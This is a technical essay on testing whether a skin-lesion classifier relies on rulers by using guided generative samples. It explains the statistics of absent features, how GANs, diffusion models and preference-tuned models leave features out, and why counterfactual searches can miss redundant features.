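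The algebra above is more permissive than the view Brewer attacks. Whenever q is above zero and r is above 1, each blank picture is weak evidence that the classifier is indifferent to rulers, even if nobody expected a ruler in it. But this evidence may be so weak that the engineers would learn more from testing an auxiliary hypothesis, such as that their generator can draw a ruler.

### The comparison has to be with unguided samples

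The base rate in the formula is how often the feature appears in the generator's images, which can differ a lot from how often it appears in real photographs. Mikołajczyk and colleagues counted artifacts by hand and found rulers in 287 of 1,000 real photographs of malignant lesions, but in 41 of 1,000 images from a GAN trained on malignant lesions alone.

If the hospital had guided that GAN with its own classifier and found rulers in 4% of the results, the classifier would seem to have removed about six of every seven rulers compared with the real photographs. But it would seem to have had no effect compared with the GAN's unguided output, and this second comparison isolates the classifier's effect. The engineers should therefore draw an unguided batch from the same generator, with the same prompts or class labels and the same sampler settings, so that only the guidance differs.

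They also need to count rulers the same way in both batches. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, report 3,445 cases of ruler marks among the 25,331 images of ISIC 2019, a widely used public collection, or about 14%. Mikołajczyk and colleagues, who sampled from ISIC 2019 and 2020 together, found rulers in 21% of benign images and 29% of malignant ones. These rates may differ partly because the images differ and partly because the researchers had different definitions of a ruler. Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *DermArtifactDB*, count any visible part of a scale, down to a single graduation mark. Someone who counts only whole rulers will get a lower rate from the same images. Ideally, the person counting shouldn't know which batch an image came from.

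If the unguided batch contains a fair number of rulers, the engineers can estimate r without any guided samples. They run the classifier on the whole batch, raise each score to the power γ, and compare the average for the pictures with rulers to the average for the rest. This works best at low γ, because at high γ a few top-scoring pictures dominate both averages. Guidance is more useful when rulers are rare, since it makes a rewarded feature common enough to find. But the base rate is also hardest to measure for rare features. At q = 0.001, the engineers need about 3,000 unguided pictures for a 95% chance of seeing at least one ruler.

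### The rule of three

Medical statisticians have a shortcut for counts of zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained it to surgeons who were reporting operations with no complications. If none of n patients had a given complication, the upper 95% limit on its true rate is about 3/n. To derive it, one looks for the highest rate p that would still give a run of n zeros 5% of the time:

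$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is meant for n above 30, but Eypasch and colleagues note that even at n = 20 it gives 15%, when the exact value is 14%. They applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major injury to a blood vessel. The upper limits ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, so some of the series provided very little evidence about safety.

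For the hospital's 200 pictures, the rule gives an upper limit of 1.5% on how often the guided sampler draws rulers. Converting this to a limit on r requires the base rate, q. If q is 0.001, the limit on r is about 15, so the classifier could strongly favour rulers even though none appeared in the pictures. If q is 0.2, r is at most about 0.06, which means the classifier penalises rulers heavily.

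The rule also assumes independent observations. Guided samples from fresh random noise are independent, but samples from activation maximisation may not be. If 200 runs converge on the same five pictures, n is closer to five than to 200.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a medical review guideline, recommends asking two questions about any report of zero events: how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. Both questions also apply when a feature is missing from generated samples, and a large sample doesn't settle the first. If a generator blurs fine lines until nobody could recognise a ruler, inspecting more samples won't reveal one, just as researchers who never ask patients about side effects can miss them even in a large trial.

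When features are rare, most of the apparent absences in a study may be unsupported. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* examined candidate RNA markers that seemed specific to tumours because nobody had detected them in samples of normal tissue. A small set of normal samples will probably lack a marker that is rare even among patients, whether or not normal tissue can produce it. Under one of the study's criteria, checking the zeros against the 3/n limit reduced the number of candidates with supported absence from 981 to 8.

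Using the upper limit as a cautious estimate can give misleading results. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns of this when the limit is used in further calculations, and recommends using all the available information about the rate instead. In the ruler case, suppose the engineers draw 200 unguided pictures, find no rulers, and set the base rate at the upper limit of 1.5%. With r = 10, they would then expect rulers in 13% of their guided samples, so 200 guided samples without a ruler would seem to favour indifference by about 100 billion to one. The correct ratio is 6 if the true base rate is 0.1%, and 1 if the generator can't draw rulers at all.

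### Enrichment without reliance, and reliance without enrichment

The value r compares all the pictures with rulers to all the pictures without them. The two groups may differ in other ways too, so r may reflect more than the classifier's response to rulers, although we have treated it as a measure of that response so far.

The classifier in the earlier example uses only lesion size. If the generator reproduces that example's 100 photographs, then at γ = 1, r is 0.68/0.32, or about 2.1, and lesion size alone raises the share of pictures with rulers from 50% to 68%. At γ = 10 the share reaches 80%, because nearly every guided sample shows a large lesion and 80% of those come with a ruler.

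A correlation between features can also hide a classifier's reliance on one of them. Suppose a classifier gives 0.6 to large lesions and 0.2 to small ones, and adds 0.1 whenever there is a ruler. Suppose the generator mostly puts rulers next to small lesions, so that 25% of its pictures with rulers show a large lesion, compared with 50% of its pictures without rulers. The average score is then 0.40 both with and without rulers. At γ = 1, r is therefore 1, and guided samples will show no enrichment of rulers, however many are generated, even though a ruler raises the score of every picture that contains one.

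Generators do sometimes change correlations like this. In counts by Mikołajczyk and colleagues, rulers were somewhat more common beside malignant lesions than benign ones in the real photographs. In images from their class-conditional GAN, rulers were more common beside benign lesions, with 186 per 1,000 benign images and 110 per 1,000 malignant ones.

Strong guidance can also hide a classifier's reliance on a feature, so turning up the guidance to bring out a weak effect may remove it. Suppose that 10% of pictures score 0.99 with or without a ruler, and that in the other 90% a ruler raises the score from 0.10 to 0.50. At γ = 1, r is about 2.9. At γ = 10, it falls to about 1.01, because nearly all the weight in both groups is now on the pictures that score 0.99 with or without a ruler.

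### Real samplers miss the target

Rejection sampling follows the formula for q′ exactly, but guided diffusion generally doesn't, as Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues prove in *What does guidance do?* (2024). To follow the formula, guided diffusion would have to weight the clean pictures by the classifier's score and then add noise. Instead, it applies the classifier's influence to pictures that already contain noise, which gives a different result.

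In one of the paper's examples, the two classes don't overlap, and stronger guidance pushes samples towards the part of the target class farthest from the other class. Reweighting pictures by class probability wouldn't do this, because every picture in the target class has a class probability of 1 and so gets the same weight at any positive γ. If the same happened with skin lesions, and rulers mostly appeared in pictures of borderline lesions, strong guidance could make rulers rarer in the samples even though the classifier scores those pictures as highly as any others. The results are for simple mathematical distributions, so they can't show how large the effect would be for a real lesion generator.

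Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, find a related effect when there is no separate classifier. In their model, guidance exaggerates the features of a class and concentrates the samples around the picture that the sampler would produce if its starting noise were all zeros. They saw both effects in large image generators, though the concentration was limited. The problem also occurs in models that generate by filling in masked symbols. In the worked example in *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025), the samples depart from the intended distribution at every positive guidance setting.

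The formula is most reliable at γ = 1. Guided diffusion approximately reaches its target there if the estimates at each step are accurate, according to *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026). Rejection sampling is also practical at γ = 1. If the average malignancy score is 0.2, the engineers would need about 500 unguided pictures to keep 100. When guided diffusion and rejection sampling give clearly different ruler rates at the same γ, the difference comes from the diffusion sampler.

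### Weighing the rival explanations

A likelihood ratio compares two explanations, but the engineers have several to consider. Bayes' rule handles them together. For each explanation E,

$$P(E \mid \text{no rulers}) = \frac{P(\text{no rulers} \mid E)\,P(E)}{\sum_{E'} P(\text{no rulers} \mid E')\,P(E')}$$

P(E) is how probable the explanation seemed beforehand, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the explanations.

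Suppose the engineers start with a 50% chance that the classifier rewards rulers (r = 10) and a 50% chance that it ignores them. They also think there is a 70% chance that the generator draws rulers at a rate of 1%, and a 30% chance that it can't draw them. The two questions are independent. They then find no ruler in 100 guided pictures.

| Explanation | Before | Probability of no rulers | After |
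|---|---|---|---|
| Generator draws rulers, classifier ignores them | 35% | 0.37 | 30% |
| Generator draws rulers, classifier rewards them | 35% | 0.00007 | under 0.01% |
| Generator can't draw rulers, classifier ignores them | 15% | 1 | 35% |
| Generator can't draw rulers, classifier rewards them | 15% | 1 | 35% |

The chance that the classifier rewards rulers has fallen only from 50% to 35%, while the chance that the generator can't draw them has risen from 30% to 70%.

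As guided pictures without a ruler accumulate, they become weaker evidence about the classifier. After 200, the chance that the classifier rewards rulers is back up to 43%, and after 500 it is almost 50% again. A working generator would have drawn a ruler by then even if the classifier didn't reward rulers, so the engineers are now nearly certain that theirs can't draw one, and they have learned almost nothing about the classifier.

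If rulers appeared in about 1% of the pictures in an unguided batch, we would know that the generator can draw them. The same 100 guided pictures would then reduce the chance that the classifier rewards rulers to about 1 in 5,500.

That figure assumes the guided sampler works as intended. If there is a 5% chance that guidance removes rulers regardless of what the classifier does, the chance that the classifier rewards rulers is 11%. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the sampler, and taking more samples won't reduce that doubt.

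More samples also cannot distinguish a classifier that ignores rulers everywhere from one that responds to them only in pictures the generator never produces. For any number of samples, the probability that none contain rulers is the same for both classifiers, so the likelihood ratio between them is always 1.

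## When is it the generator that leaves the feature out?

The last worked example used an invented figure, a 30% chance that the hospital's generator could not draw rulers. For some generators, that figure would be too low. The GAN that Mikołajczyk and colleagues trained on malignant lesions drew far fewer rulers than the real photographs contained, and other GANs have left out whole kinds of object. The engineers can improve on a guess because the way a generator learns makes some omissions much more likely than others.

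### How a GAN can drop rulers and still pass

A GAN's discriminator usually evaluates one image at a time. It can detect a ruler with distorted tick marks, but a photograph without a ruler is realistic, so no single image shows that the generator leaves rulers out.

We can work out how weak the signal is. The best possible discriminator rates an image x as real with probability

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_G(x)}$$

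Suppose 14% of real photographs contain a ruler, and the generator never produces one but is otherwise perfect. All its pictures are then of the kinds found in the other 86%, and it produces each kind 1/0.86 times as often as it should. D* is therefore 0.86/1.86, or 0.46, for everything it produces, compared with 0.50 for a perfect generator.

The score of 0.46 is also the same for every picture the generator draws, so no small change to any of them would raise it. The discriminator would rate a ruler photograph as certainly real, but the generator gets feedback only on the pictures it draws. Real discriminators' scores change less abruptly than this ideal one's, so they might rise slightly as a picture becomes more like a ruler photograph.

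The generator's training does not directly reward variety. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by turning every list of random numbers into the one picture that the discriminator rates most highly. The discriminator then learns to reject that picture, and the generator moves on to another. On toy data made of several separate clusters of points, a GAN can cycle through the clusters indefinitely, producing one at a time. With real images, total collapse to a single picture is rare, but partial collapse is common, where many pictures share the same colours or textures, or show the same dog from different sides. One remedy is to let the discriminator compare each picture with the rest of its batch. This helps against near-copies, but a batch of varied lesions without rulers could still get through.

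### Which mistake costs more

Some measures of fit penalise omissions heavily and others hardly at all. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how far one distribution is from another, can do either, depending on which distribution comes first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

Suppose 10% of real photographs contain rulers. One faulty generator never draws rulers but is otherwise perfect. With another, a tenth of the images are garbage that no camera could produce, and the rest show rulers and everything else at the right rates.

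| Fault | KL(data ‖ generator) | KL(generator ‖ data) |
|---|---|---|
| Never draws rulers | infinite | 0.105 |
| A tenth of output is garbage | 0.105 | infinite |

A generator trained to minimise KL(generator ‖ data) would lower its loss by leaving rulers out if it couldn't draw them convincingly. Maximum-likelihood training instead minimises KL(data ‖ generator), which favours covering all the data, even if some samples are unrealistic.

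Mode collapse in GANs is more likely to come from the back-and-forth between generator and discriminator during training than from the objective. Researchers used to blame the objective because the standard one behaves somewhat more like KL(generator ‖ data). But GANs trained to minimise KL(data ‖ generator) also produce few kinds of picture, and GANs often drop more kinds than either measure would favour.

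### Rare features and rare combinations

Diffusion models learn by removing noise from real photographs, so every photograph with a ruler contributes to the training error. That is a reason to expect them to omit fewer features entirely than GANs do. But a rare feature adds little to that error. If it appears in 0.1% of the images, and the network's error on those images is twice its error on the rest, the average error rises by only 0.1%.

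Combinations are rarer still. The public ISIC 2019 collection has 3,445 images with ruler marks. If 1% of lesions were of some unusual type, and rulers were equally common with all types, only about 34 of those images would show the unusual type. A generator could learn to draw both rulers and the unusual type, yet almost never put them together. A sample with a ruler next to an ordinary mole wouldn't show whether the generator can draw a ruler next to the unusual type.

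A diffusion-style model can also lose variety because of how its network is built. Cui, Pehlevan and Lu (2025), in *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion*, study a model simple enough that they can calculate what it will generate when the data have very many dimensions. Leaving out a term for the noise level, its denoising network is

$$f(x) = b\,x + \frac{w}{\sqrt{d}}\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{w^{\top}x}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

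where d is the number of dimensions and σ is a fixed curve. The weights w belong to a few hidden units, which learn the most important directions in which the data vary. The number b is the strength of the skip connection, which passes a scaled copy of the noisy input straight to the output. In any direction that the hidden units haven't learned, the model can produce only a plain Gaussian spread, and b controls how wide it is.

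Training sets b according to the variance of the data averaged over all directions. Images vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most, so this average and b are both small, and the generated images vary too little. Cui and colleagues tried this with two hidden units and a Gaussian distribution that had the same covariances as pictures of handwritten sevens. The generated distribution was clearly narrower than the real one. When they trained a second model on the output of the first, the new distribution was narrower still and had lost its meaningful structure.

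The model also learned its two main directions one after the other, and the horizontal bar of the seven appeared in the samples only once it was learning the second. Stopping the training sooner would have produced a generator that left out the bar. Cui and colleagues suggest that fixing b at a higher value might help, and real image generators are much larger and more complicated than this model. Their result therefore shows one way a diffusion model can lose a feature, but not how often large ones do.

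### Counting what is missing

The obvious way to find an omission is to compare how often a feature appears in generated and real images. Santurkar, Schmidt and Madry (2018), in *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions*, used a classifier to count classes. They trained GANs without class labels on datasets with equal numbers of images in each class, trained a classifier on the same data, and used it to label the GANs' samples. A GAN that had learned its dataset would have produced the classes in equal numbers.

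Five kinds of GAN trained on faces and four trained on photographs of scenes all produced clearly unbalanced classes. With three classes of scene the shares were fairly even, but with five some classes nearly vanished. Different GANs often collapsed onto the same classes. The favoured class could also change wildly during training, so what a GAN leaves out may depend on when its training stopped.

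Santurkar and colleagues then tested whether GANs lose variety within a class. They trained one GAN on smiling faces and another on unsmiling ones, trained a new classifier on the output of both, and tested it on real faces. A deep network trained on real photographs had 92.4% accuracy. When it was trained on GAN images, its accuracy was between 55.8% and 65.3%, depending on the type of GAN, and guessing would give about 50%. Training on a random subset of only about 150 real photographs gave 71.2%.

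The GAN faces looked right individually, since a classifier trained on real faces agreed with the intended label for 93% to 98% of them. Some of the gap may come from flaws peculiar to GAN images, which a deep network can easily learn to depend on, rather than from missing variety. But a much simpler classifier also did worse when trained on GAN data, and drawing ten times as many GAN faces improved its accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points.

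This method can count only what someone has labelled, so it can overlook a missing object, such as a ruler, that is not a labelled class. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured objects inside scenes. They used a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to one of 336 kinds of object, to compare how much area each kind took up in 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones.

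For bedrooms, they summed up the differences in a single distance, where lower is better. It was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN, the newest of the three. Two random batches of real bedroom images were 5.57 apart, so StyleGAN was getting close. It still generated too few doors, wardrobes and people. A Progressive GAN trained on churches generated too few people, cars and fences.

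A low count doesn't show whether the generator can draw a fence at all. Bau and colleagues therefore took real photographs that contained a neglected object and looked for the closest picture the generator could make. Searching through all 15 layers of a Progressive GAN tends to get stuck, and then nobody can tell whether the generator failed or the search did. They made the problem easier by splitting the generator G into some early layers and a later part, G_f:

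1. An encoder network estimates which code would produce the photograph.
2. The early layers turn that code into a set of intermediate values, r.
3. A search adjusts r until G_f(r) looks as much like the photograph as possible, with a penalty that discourages values the early layers would be unlikely to produce.

G_f can draw everything that G can, because the early layers only supply one particular r. So if G_f can't reproduce a fence even when the search can adjust r freely, G can't either. The method was more than 99% accurate on pictures the generator had made, so a large failure on a real photograph is unlikely to be caused by the search. But the check used only 100 pictures, and the kinds of pictures the generator very rarely draws might be harder to recover.

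The GAN left people and fences out of its reconstructions rather than blurring or distorting them, and the rest of the scene was still there. This kind of omission is hard to spot by looking at a generator's samples, because nothing in them looks odd.

The engineers could run the same test on real photographs of lesions beside rulers. If the reconstructions showed bare skin where the rulers had been, the 200 guided pictures would be no evidence about rulers. Reconstructions that kept the rulers would be encouraging but not conclusive, because G_f may be able to produce things that the whole generator can't.

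The engineers also cannot assume that a generator will reproduce a common feature. The church GAN neglected people but not fountains, although people were more common in the training photographs. Bau and colleagues leave the reason open.

### Why a good overall score says little about rulers

Developers usually report a generator's variety as a single number. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, get one from the birthday paradox, the fact that among 23 people two probably share a birthday. If a generator draws N different pictures equally often, the chance of a duplicate among M samples is about

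$$1 - e^{-M^2/2N}$$

so duplicates become likely when M is somewhere near the square root of N. The test runs as follows. Draw a batch of pictures, have a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, check these by eye for duplicates, and repeat with new batches.

For DCGAN, an early GAN trained on more than 200,000 photographs of faces, batches of about 400 contained a duplicate at least half the time. That suggests it can produce roughly 400², or 160,000, distinct faces, which is fewer than the training set contains. For ALI, another GAN, duplicates were that frequent in batches of 1,000, which suggests about a million distinct faces. The duplicates were not copies of training photographs, so memorisation doesn't explain them. Arora and Zhang also found that the number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator, up to a point. They call that experiment crude,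 but it fits an earlier theoretical result that a small discriminator can't force a generator to produce very varied samples.

A known weakness of the test is that one very common picture can make a generator look less varied than it is. If one picture made up 10% of the output, a batch of 20 would probably contain it twice, even if the generator never repeated any other picture. Variety can also differ greatly between classes, so an average over them can be badly misleading. In a GAN trained on ten classes of small images, batches of 50 were enough to find duplicate cars or frogs, but aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships needed 500. By the same squaring rule, the GAN could produce about 2,500 different cars and 250,000 different ships. Even a very large number of different images would not show that the generator can draw a particular feature, since it could produce a million different lesions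 without ever drawing a ruler.

More recent scores use a pre-trained network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then compare the real and generated images as two sets of points. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) describes the main ones. Precision is the share of generated images that fall in the region where real images lie. Recall is the share of real images that fall in the region the generator can reach. The exact shape of each region is unknown, so software approximates it by drawing a ball around each image, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour, and combining the balls. An outlier has only distant neighbours, so its ball can cover a lot of space where no real image would be.

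Density and coverage are meant to be less sensitive to this. Both use balls around the real images only. Density counts how many of these balls each generated image falls in, averages the counts, and divides by k. Coverage is the share of the N real images x_i whose ball B_i contains at least one generated image:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some generated image lies in } B_i\big]$$

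Precision and density are meant to measure realism, so they can't reveal an omission. Salvy and colleagues test such scores by gradually replacing images from nine of ten classes with more images from the tenth. Every image is still real, so a sound measure of realism should stay near its maximum even as the other nine classes disappear.

Coverage should fall in that test, but it could easily miss the hospital's problem. Suppose 100 of the hospital's 10,000 real photographs show a malignant lesion with a ruler, and the generator never draws that combination. This omission can lower coverage by at most 0.01, and it may not lower it at all. The pre-trained network's numbers might mostly describe the lesion, in which case a generated picture of a similar lesion without a ruler would land in the ball around a real photograph with one.

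Coverage also measures frequency poorly. One generated picture can lie in many balls, so a generator that draws rulers far too rarely may score as well as one that draws them at the right rate. Salvy and colleagues' version, Clipped Coverage, counts up to k generated images in each ball, which should make wrong frequencies easier to notice. They calibrate the score so that 0.9 means "as good as 90% good samples and 10% bad ones". But it still averages over all the real images, and the 100 that matter here are only 1% of them.

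The scores have more basic faults too. In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) ran a series of simple checks on six pairs of realism and variety scores, using artificial data for which they knew how the scores should behave. Every score failed many of the checks. In one check, the real and generated data differ in a single dimension and agree in many others, much as they would if a generator got everything right except rulers.

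### Guidance and preference training

Engineers also narrow a generator's output on purpose, because typical samples tend to look better. Both classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance can do this, and text-to-image systems commonly use classifier-free guidance by default. A batch drawn without the hospital's classifier may already be narrower than what the model has learned, and lowering the default guidance strength might bring back some rulers.

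The counts by Santurkar and by Bau come from GANs that are many years old, so their figures are not a sound basis for guessing what a current diffusion model leaves out. The same counting method works on any image generator.

Language models have a similar problem when engineers use them to write test inputs for a text classifier, such as a spam filter. Developers usually train a chat model further on human preferences. In a common version of this training, the model earns a reward r(x) for each text x and pays a penalty for moving away from the original model, p_old. The training maximises

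$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{old}})$$

where β sets the size of the penalty. The distribution that does best is

$$p(x) \propto p_{\text{old}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

This has the same form as the target of guided sampling, with human preference in place of the classifier.

Suppose engineers want to know whether a spam filter responds to misspelled words. The original model misspells something in 10% of its emails. Raters dislike this, so a misspelling lowers the reward by 1. With β = 0.25, the odds of a misspelling fall by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, so only 0.2% of the emails now contain one. A batch of 200 emails would contain no misspellings about two-thirds of the time, even before the filter had any influence.

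The penalty does little to prevent this, because it is a form of KL divergence that increases only slightly when the generator leaves something out. Removing misspellings altogether would add 0.25 × 0.105, or about 0.03, to the penalty and raise the average reward by 0.1.

Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly, and raters don't all dislike the same things, so the only way to know how far a given model has narrowed is to count. Developers are still looking for ways to prevent this narrowing, and Gwern's *‘AI mode collapse’ directory*, an online bibliography, lists papers from 2025 such as *Diverse Preference Optimization* and *Verbalized Sampling: How to Mitigate Mode Collapse and Unlock LLM Diversity*. The engineers could also ask the model for misspelled emails, but that only helps with features they have already thought of.

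### What the discriminator missed, another classifier may notice

A GAN's discriminator is itself a classifier, and it steers the generator throughout training. Even so, the finished generator may leave out a feature that a classifier could pick up.

In *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated “knowledge gaps”* (2023), Pathak and Dufour show that independently trained generators can share flaws that their own discriminators failed to remove. They trained many copies of StyleGAN2 on the same photographs of faces, each from a different random start. They then froze the generators and trained separate classifiers to tell generated faces from real ones. Classifiers trained on images from 15 of the generators correctly identified 99.3% of the images from 10 others.

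Next, they trained new generators to fool one of these classifiers as well as their own discriminators. The new generators did so easily, with no loss of image quality by the usual measure. But fresh classifiers trained on the new images detected 99.6% of the samples from unseen generators of the new kind. After four rounds of this, fresh classifiers still detected 86%. Each time, the generators lost one set of flaws and acquired another, which was again largely the same across generators.

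The flaws a classifier detects depend on its design. When a generator had learned to fool one ResNet-50 network, other ResNet-50 networks caught only 5% of its images, but Inception-v3 networks, which have a different structure, caught 51%. What a discriminator misses is therefore a poor guide to what the hospital's classifier misses, and the classifier might respond strongly to a feature that the generator left out without the discriminator detecting its absence.

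Pathak and Dufour use "knowledge gaps" to mean any regular differences between generated and real images, and they don't identify the differences. Some could be faint textures rather than missing objects. But Santurkar and colleagues also found that different GANs collapsed onto the same classes, so GANs can share omissions too. If the engineers trained a second GAN on the same photographs and it also drew no rulers, that would add less evidence about the classifier than it seems, because both GANs might have omitted rulers for the same reason.

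## When does the search miss a feature the classifier uses?

Suppose the hospital's engineers find rulers in their generator's unguided pictures, which shows it can draw them, and the classifier responds to rulers in ordinary photographs. A search may still return no pictures with rulers. Counterfactual edits are especially prone to this because they are designed to make the smallest change that flips the decision, which may not involve a ruler.

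### When either feature is enough

Suppose a classifier calls a lesion malignant if it has a ragged border or if there is a ruler beside it, and the search starts from a smooth mole with no ruler. Either roughening the border or adding a ruler would flip the decision, but roughening the border is the smaller edit, so a search for the smallest edit always chooses it. Even after 10,000 such moles, the generated samples would not show that the classifier also uses rulers.

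*Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021) describes a similar pattern in real methods, which tend to exaggerate or reduce the main attribute the classifier is meant to detect and so miss other attributes that would also change its decision.

Starting the search from different photographs helps. If a smooth mole has a ruler beside it, this classifier calls it malignant only because of the ruler, so the smallest edit that changes the label to benign is to remove the ruler. The engineers should therefore run edits both from malignant to benign and from benign to malignant, and include photographs that show a ruler but no signs of malignancy. These may be scarce if doctors mostly use rulers on lesions that worry them.

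An either/or rule also makes a feature harder to detect with guided sampling, even though guided sampling doesn't look for the smallest edit. Suppose the classifier gives 0.9 when either feature is present and 0.1 otherwise, and half of the generator's pictures have ragged borders, whether or not they contain rulers. At γ = 1, pictures with rulers then get 1.8 times the average weight of the rest. Stronger guidance can't raise this ratio above 2, because half of the pictures without rulers already score 0.9. If 95% of the pictures had ragged borders, the limit would be about 1.05, and the engineers would probably miss the enrichment.

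### When both features are already there

A photograph may show both a ragged border and a ruler. If the engineers erase the ruler, the classifier will still label the photograph malignant because the border is enough on its own. They might wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't use rulers.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) gives the example of two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a forest. Either match alone would have burned the forest, so neither arsonist passes the "but-for" test of causation, yet philosophers call each one an actual cause of the fire. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) describes the rough idea behind several repairs to the test. A factor counts as a cause if it passes the but-for test when we hold certain other factors fixed, possibly at values they didn't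 actually have. To test the ruler this way, we would smooth the border first and then erase the ruler.

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, give an example with three features, each either present (1) or absent (0). The classifier says yes when

$$0.4x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.1x_3 \ge 0.5$$

With all three features present, the sum is 0.6. Removing either x₂ or x₃ alone leaves 0.5, and the answer is still yes. Removing both leaves 0.4, and the answer changes to no. Someone who removed one feature at a time from this input would conclude that the classifier uses only x₁.

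A counterfactual search can do better than a single removal here. To get the classifier to label the hospital's photograph benign, the search has to smooth the border and remove the ruler, so both changes should appear in the edit.

Real classifiers have this kind of redundancy. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided ImageNet photographs into 49 squares each. They looked for minimal sets of squares that kept at least 90% of a network's original confidence when the rest were blanked out or blurred. For about 80% of the photographs, ten squares or fewer were enough. Some photographs had several separate sets, each sufficient by itself.

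It is unclear how common this is, because the paper's figures don't agree. Its widest search found an average of 1.87 non-overlapping sets per photograph, but the accompanying breakdown lists only one set for 79% of photographs and more than one for 18%. By both measures, a wider search found more sets, so a count of the ways to reach a decision depends partly on how wide the search was.

*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports the matching result for removing part of an image. In some images, a small patch was enough for the network to classify the object, but removing that patch did not lower its confidence. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found that classifiers of small photographs could stay confident with 95% of the image masked, even when people could see nothing meaningful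 in what remained. Masked images look very different from photographs, so these experiments can't show how often realistic edits have the same problem.

### When the score is too high to flip

A classifier usually computes a raw score and then converts it to a probability. With two classes, the raw score is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and the decision changes at zero. Suppose a ruler adds 3 to the log-odds of malignancy, which is a large effect. In a photograph with log-odds of 8, removing the ruler lowers them to 5. The probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.993, and the decision stays the same. In a photograph with log-odds of 1, removing the same ruler lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.12 and changes the decision.

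The engineers can avoid this mistake by recording log-odds as well as probabilities and verdicts. Testing photographs near the decision boundary also helps, because an effect of 3 is enough to flip the verdict there.

The same flattening affects guided sampling. Adding a ruler to a picture might raise its log-odds from 8 to 11, but this multiplies the picture's weight by only 1.003, even at γ = 10.

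### How small irregularities trap a search

A generator keeps the search among realistic pictures, which rules out many adversarial examples. But Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that a classifier's score can also have small, erratic variations on the data manifold. An edit can flip the decision by exploiting one of these variations, without showing how the classifier behaves more broadly. They note that most existing methods, including DiME and ACE, have no mechanism to prevent this.

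Suppose a slight change in skin texture, of size v, gives a photograph log-odds of

$$-0.2 + 0.3\sin(40v)$$

The score goes up and down as the texture changes, with no overall trend. At v = 0.04, the log-odds reach about +0.1 and the decision flips, so the search stops there with a realistic picture. An engineer looking at that picture might think the classifier uses skin texture, and would see no ruler.

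Irregularities can also stop a search before it reaches a feature that matters. Let u be the visibility of a ruler, from 0 for invisible to 1 for fully visible, and let the log-odds be

$$-2 + 3u + 0.3\sin(40u)$$

A fully visible ruler brings the log-odds to about +1.2, enough to flip the decision. But a search that starts at u = 0 and climbs in small steps gets stuck at u = 0.046, where the log-odds are about −1.6 and any small change lowers them. The ruler is then less than 5% visible, so nobody looking at the result would see it.

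### Making the search look for another way

One remedy is to generate several different edits of the same input. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) did this in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, using determinantal point processes, which are probability models that favour sets of dissimilar members.

For images, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues propose the smooth counterfactual explorer. It works as follows:

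1. Train a second network, the surrogate, to imitate the classifier. The training includes adversarial examples and blends of pairs of images, and the network's design favours smooth changes in the score. This should preserve the classifier's broad trends and remove most of its small irregularities.
2. Change the photograph in the direction that moves the surrogate's score towards the other class. The gradient passes through a diffusion model, which helps to keep the picture realistic.
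3. Restore the original pixels wherever the picture has barely changed. ACE does this once, at the end, but the smooth explorer does it after every step, so the whole search stays among edits that change only a few things.
4. Undo any change that repeats an earlier edit of the same photograph. This is the lock.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the original classifier's decision flips, then start again from the original photograph to find another edit.

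In the either/or case, the first edit would roughen the mole's border. The lock would prevent the second edit from doing the same, so it would have to flip the decision another way, such as by adding a ruler.

Bender and colleagues tested this on the square images that Bender and Morik later used. The images vary only in the brightness of the square, the brightness of the background, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. The classifier had learned to rely mainly on the background, so a good search should change the background. This is a hard test for methods that prefer small edits, because the background covers most of the picture.

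To measure diversity, they made two edits of each picture and recorded how each one changed the four known properties, as lists of numbers Δ₁ and Δ₂. The score is

$$1 - \cos(\Delta_1, \Delta_2)$$

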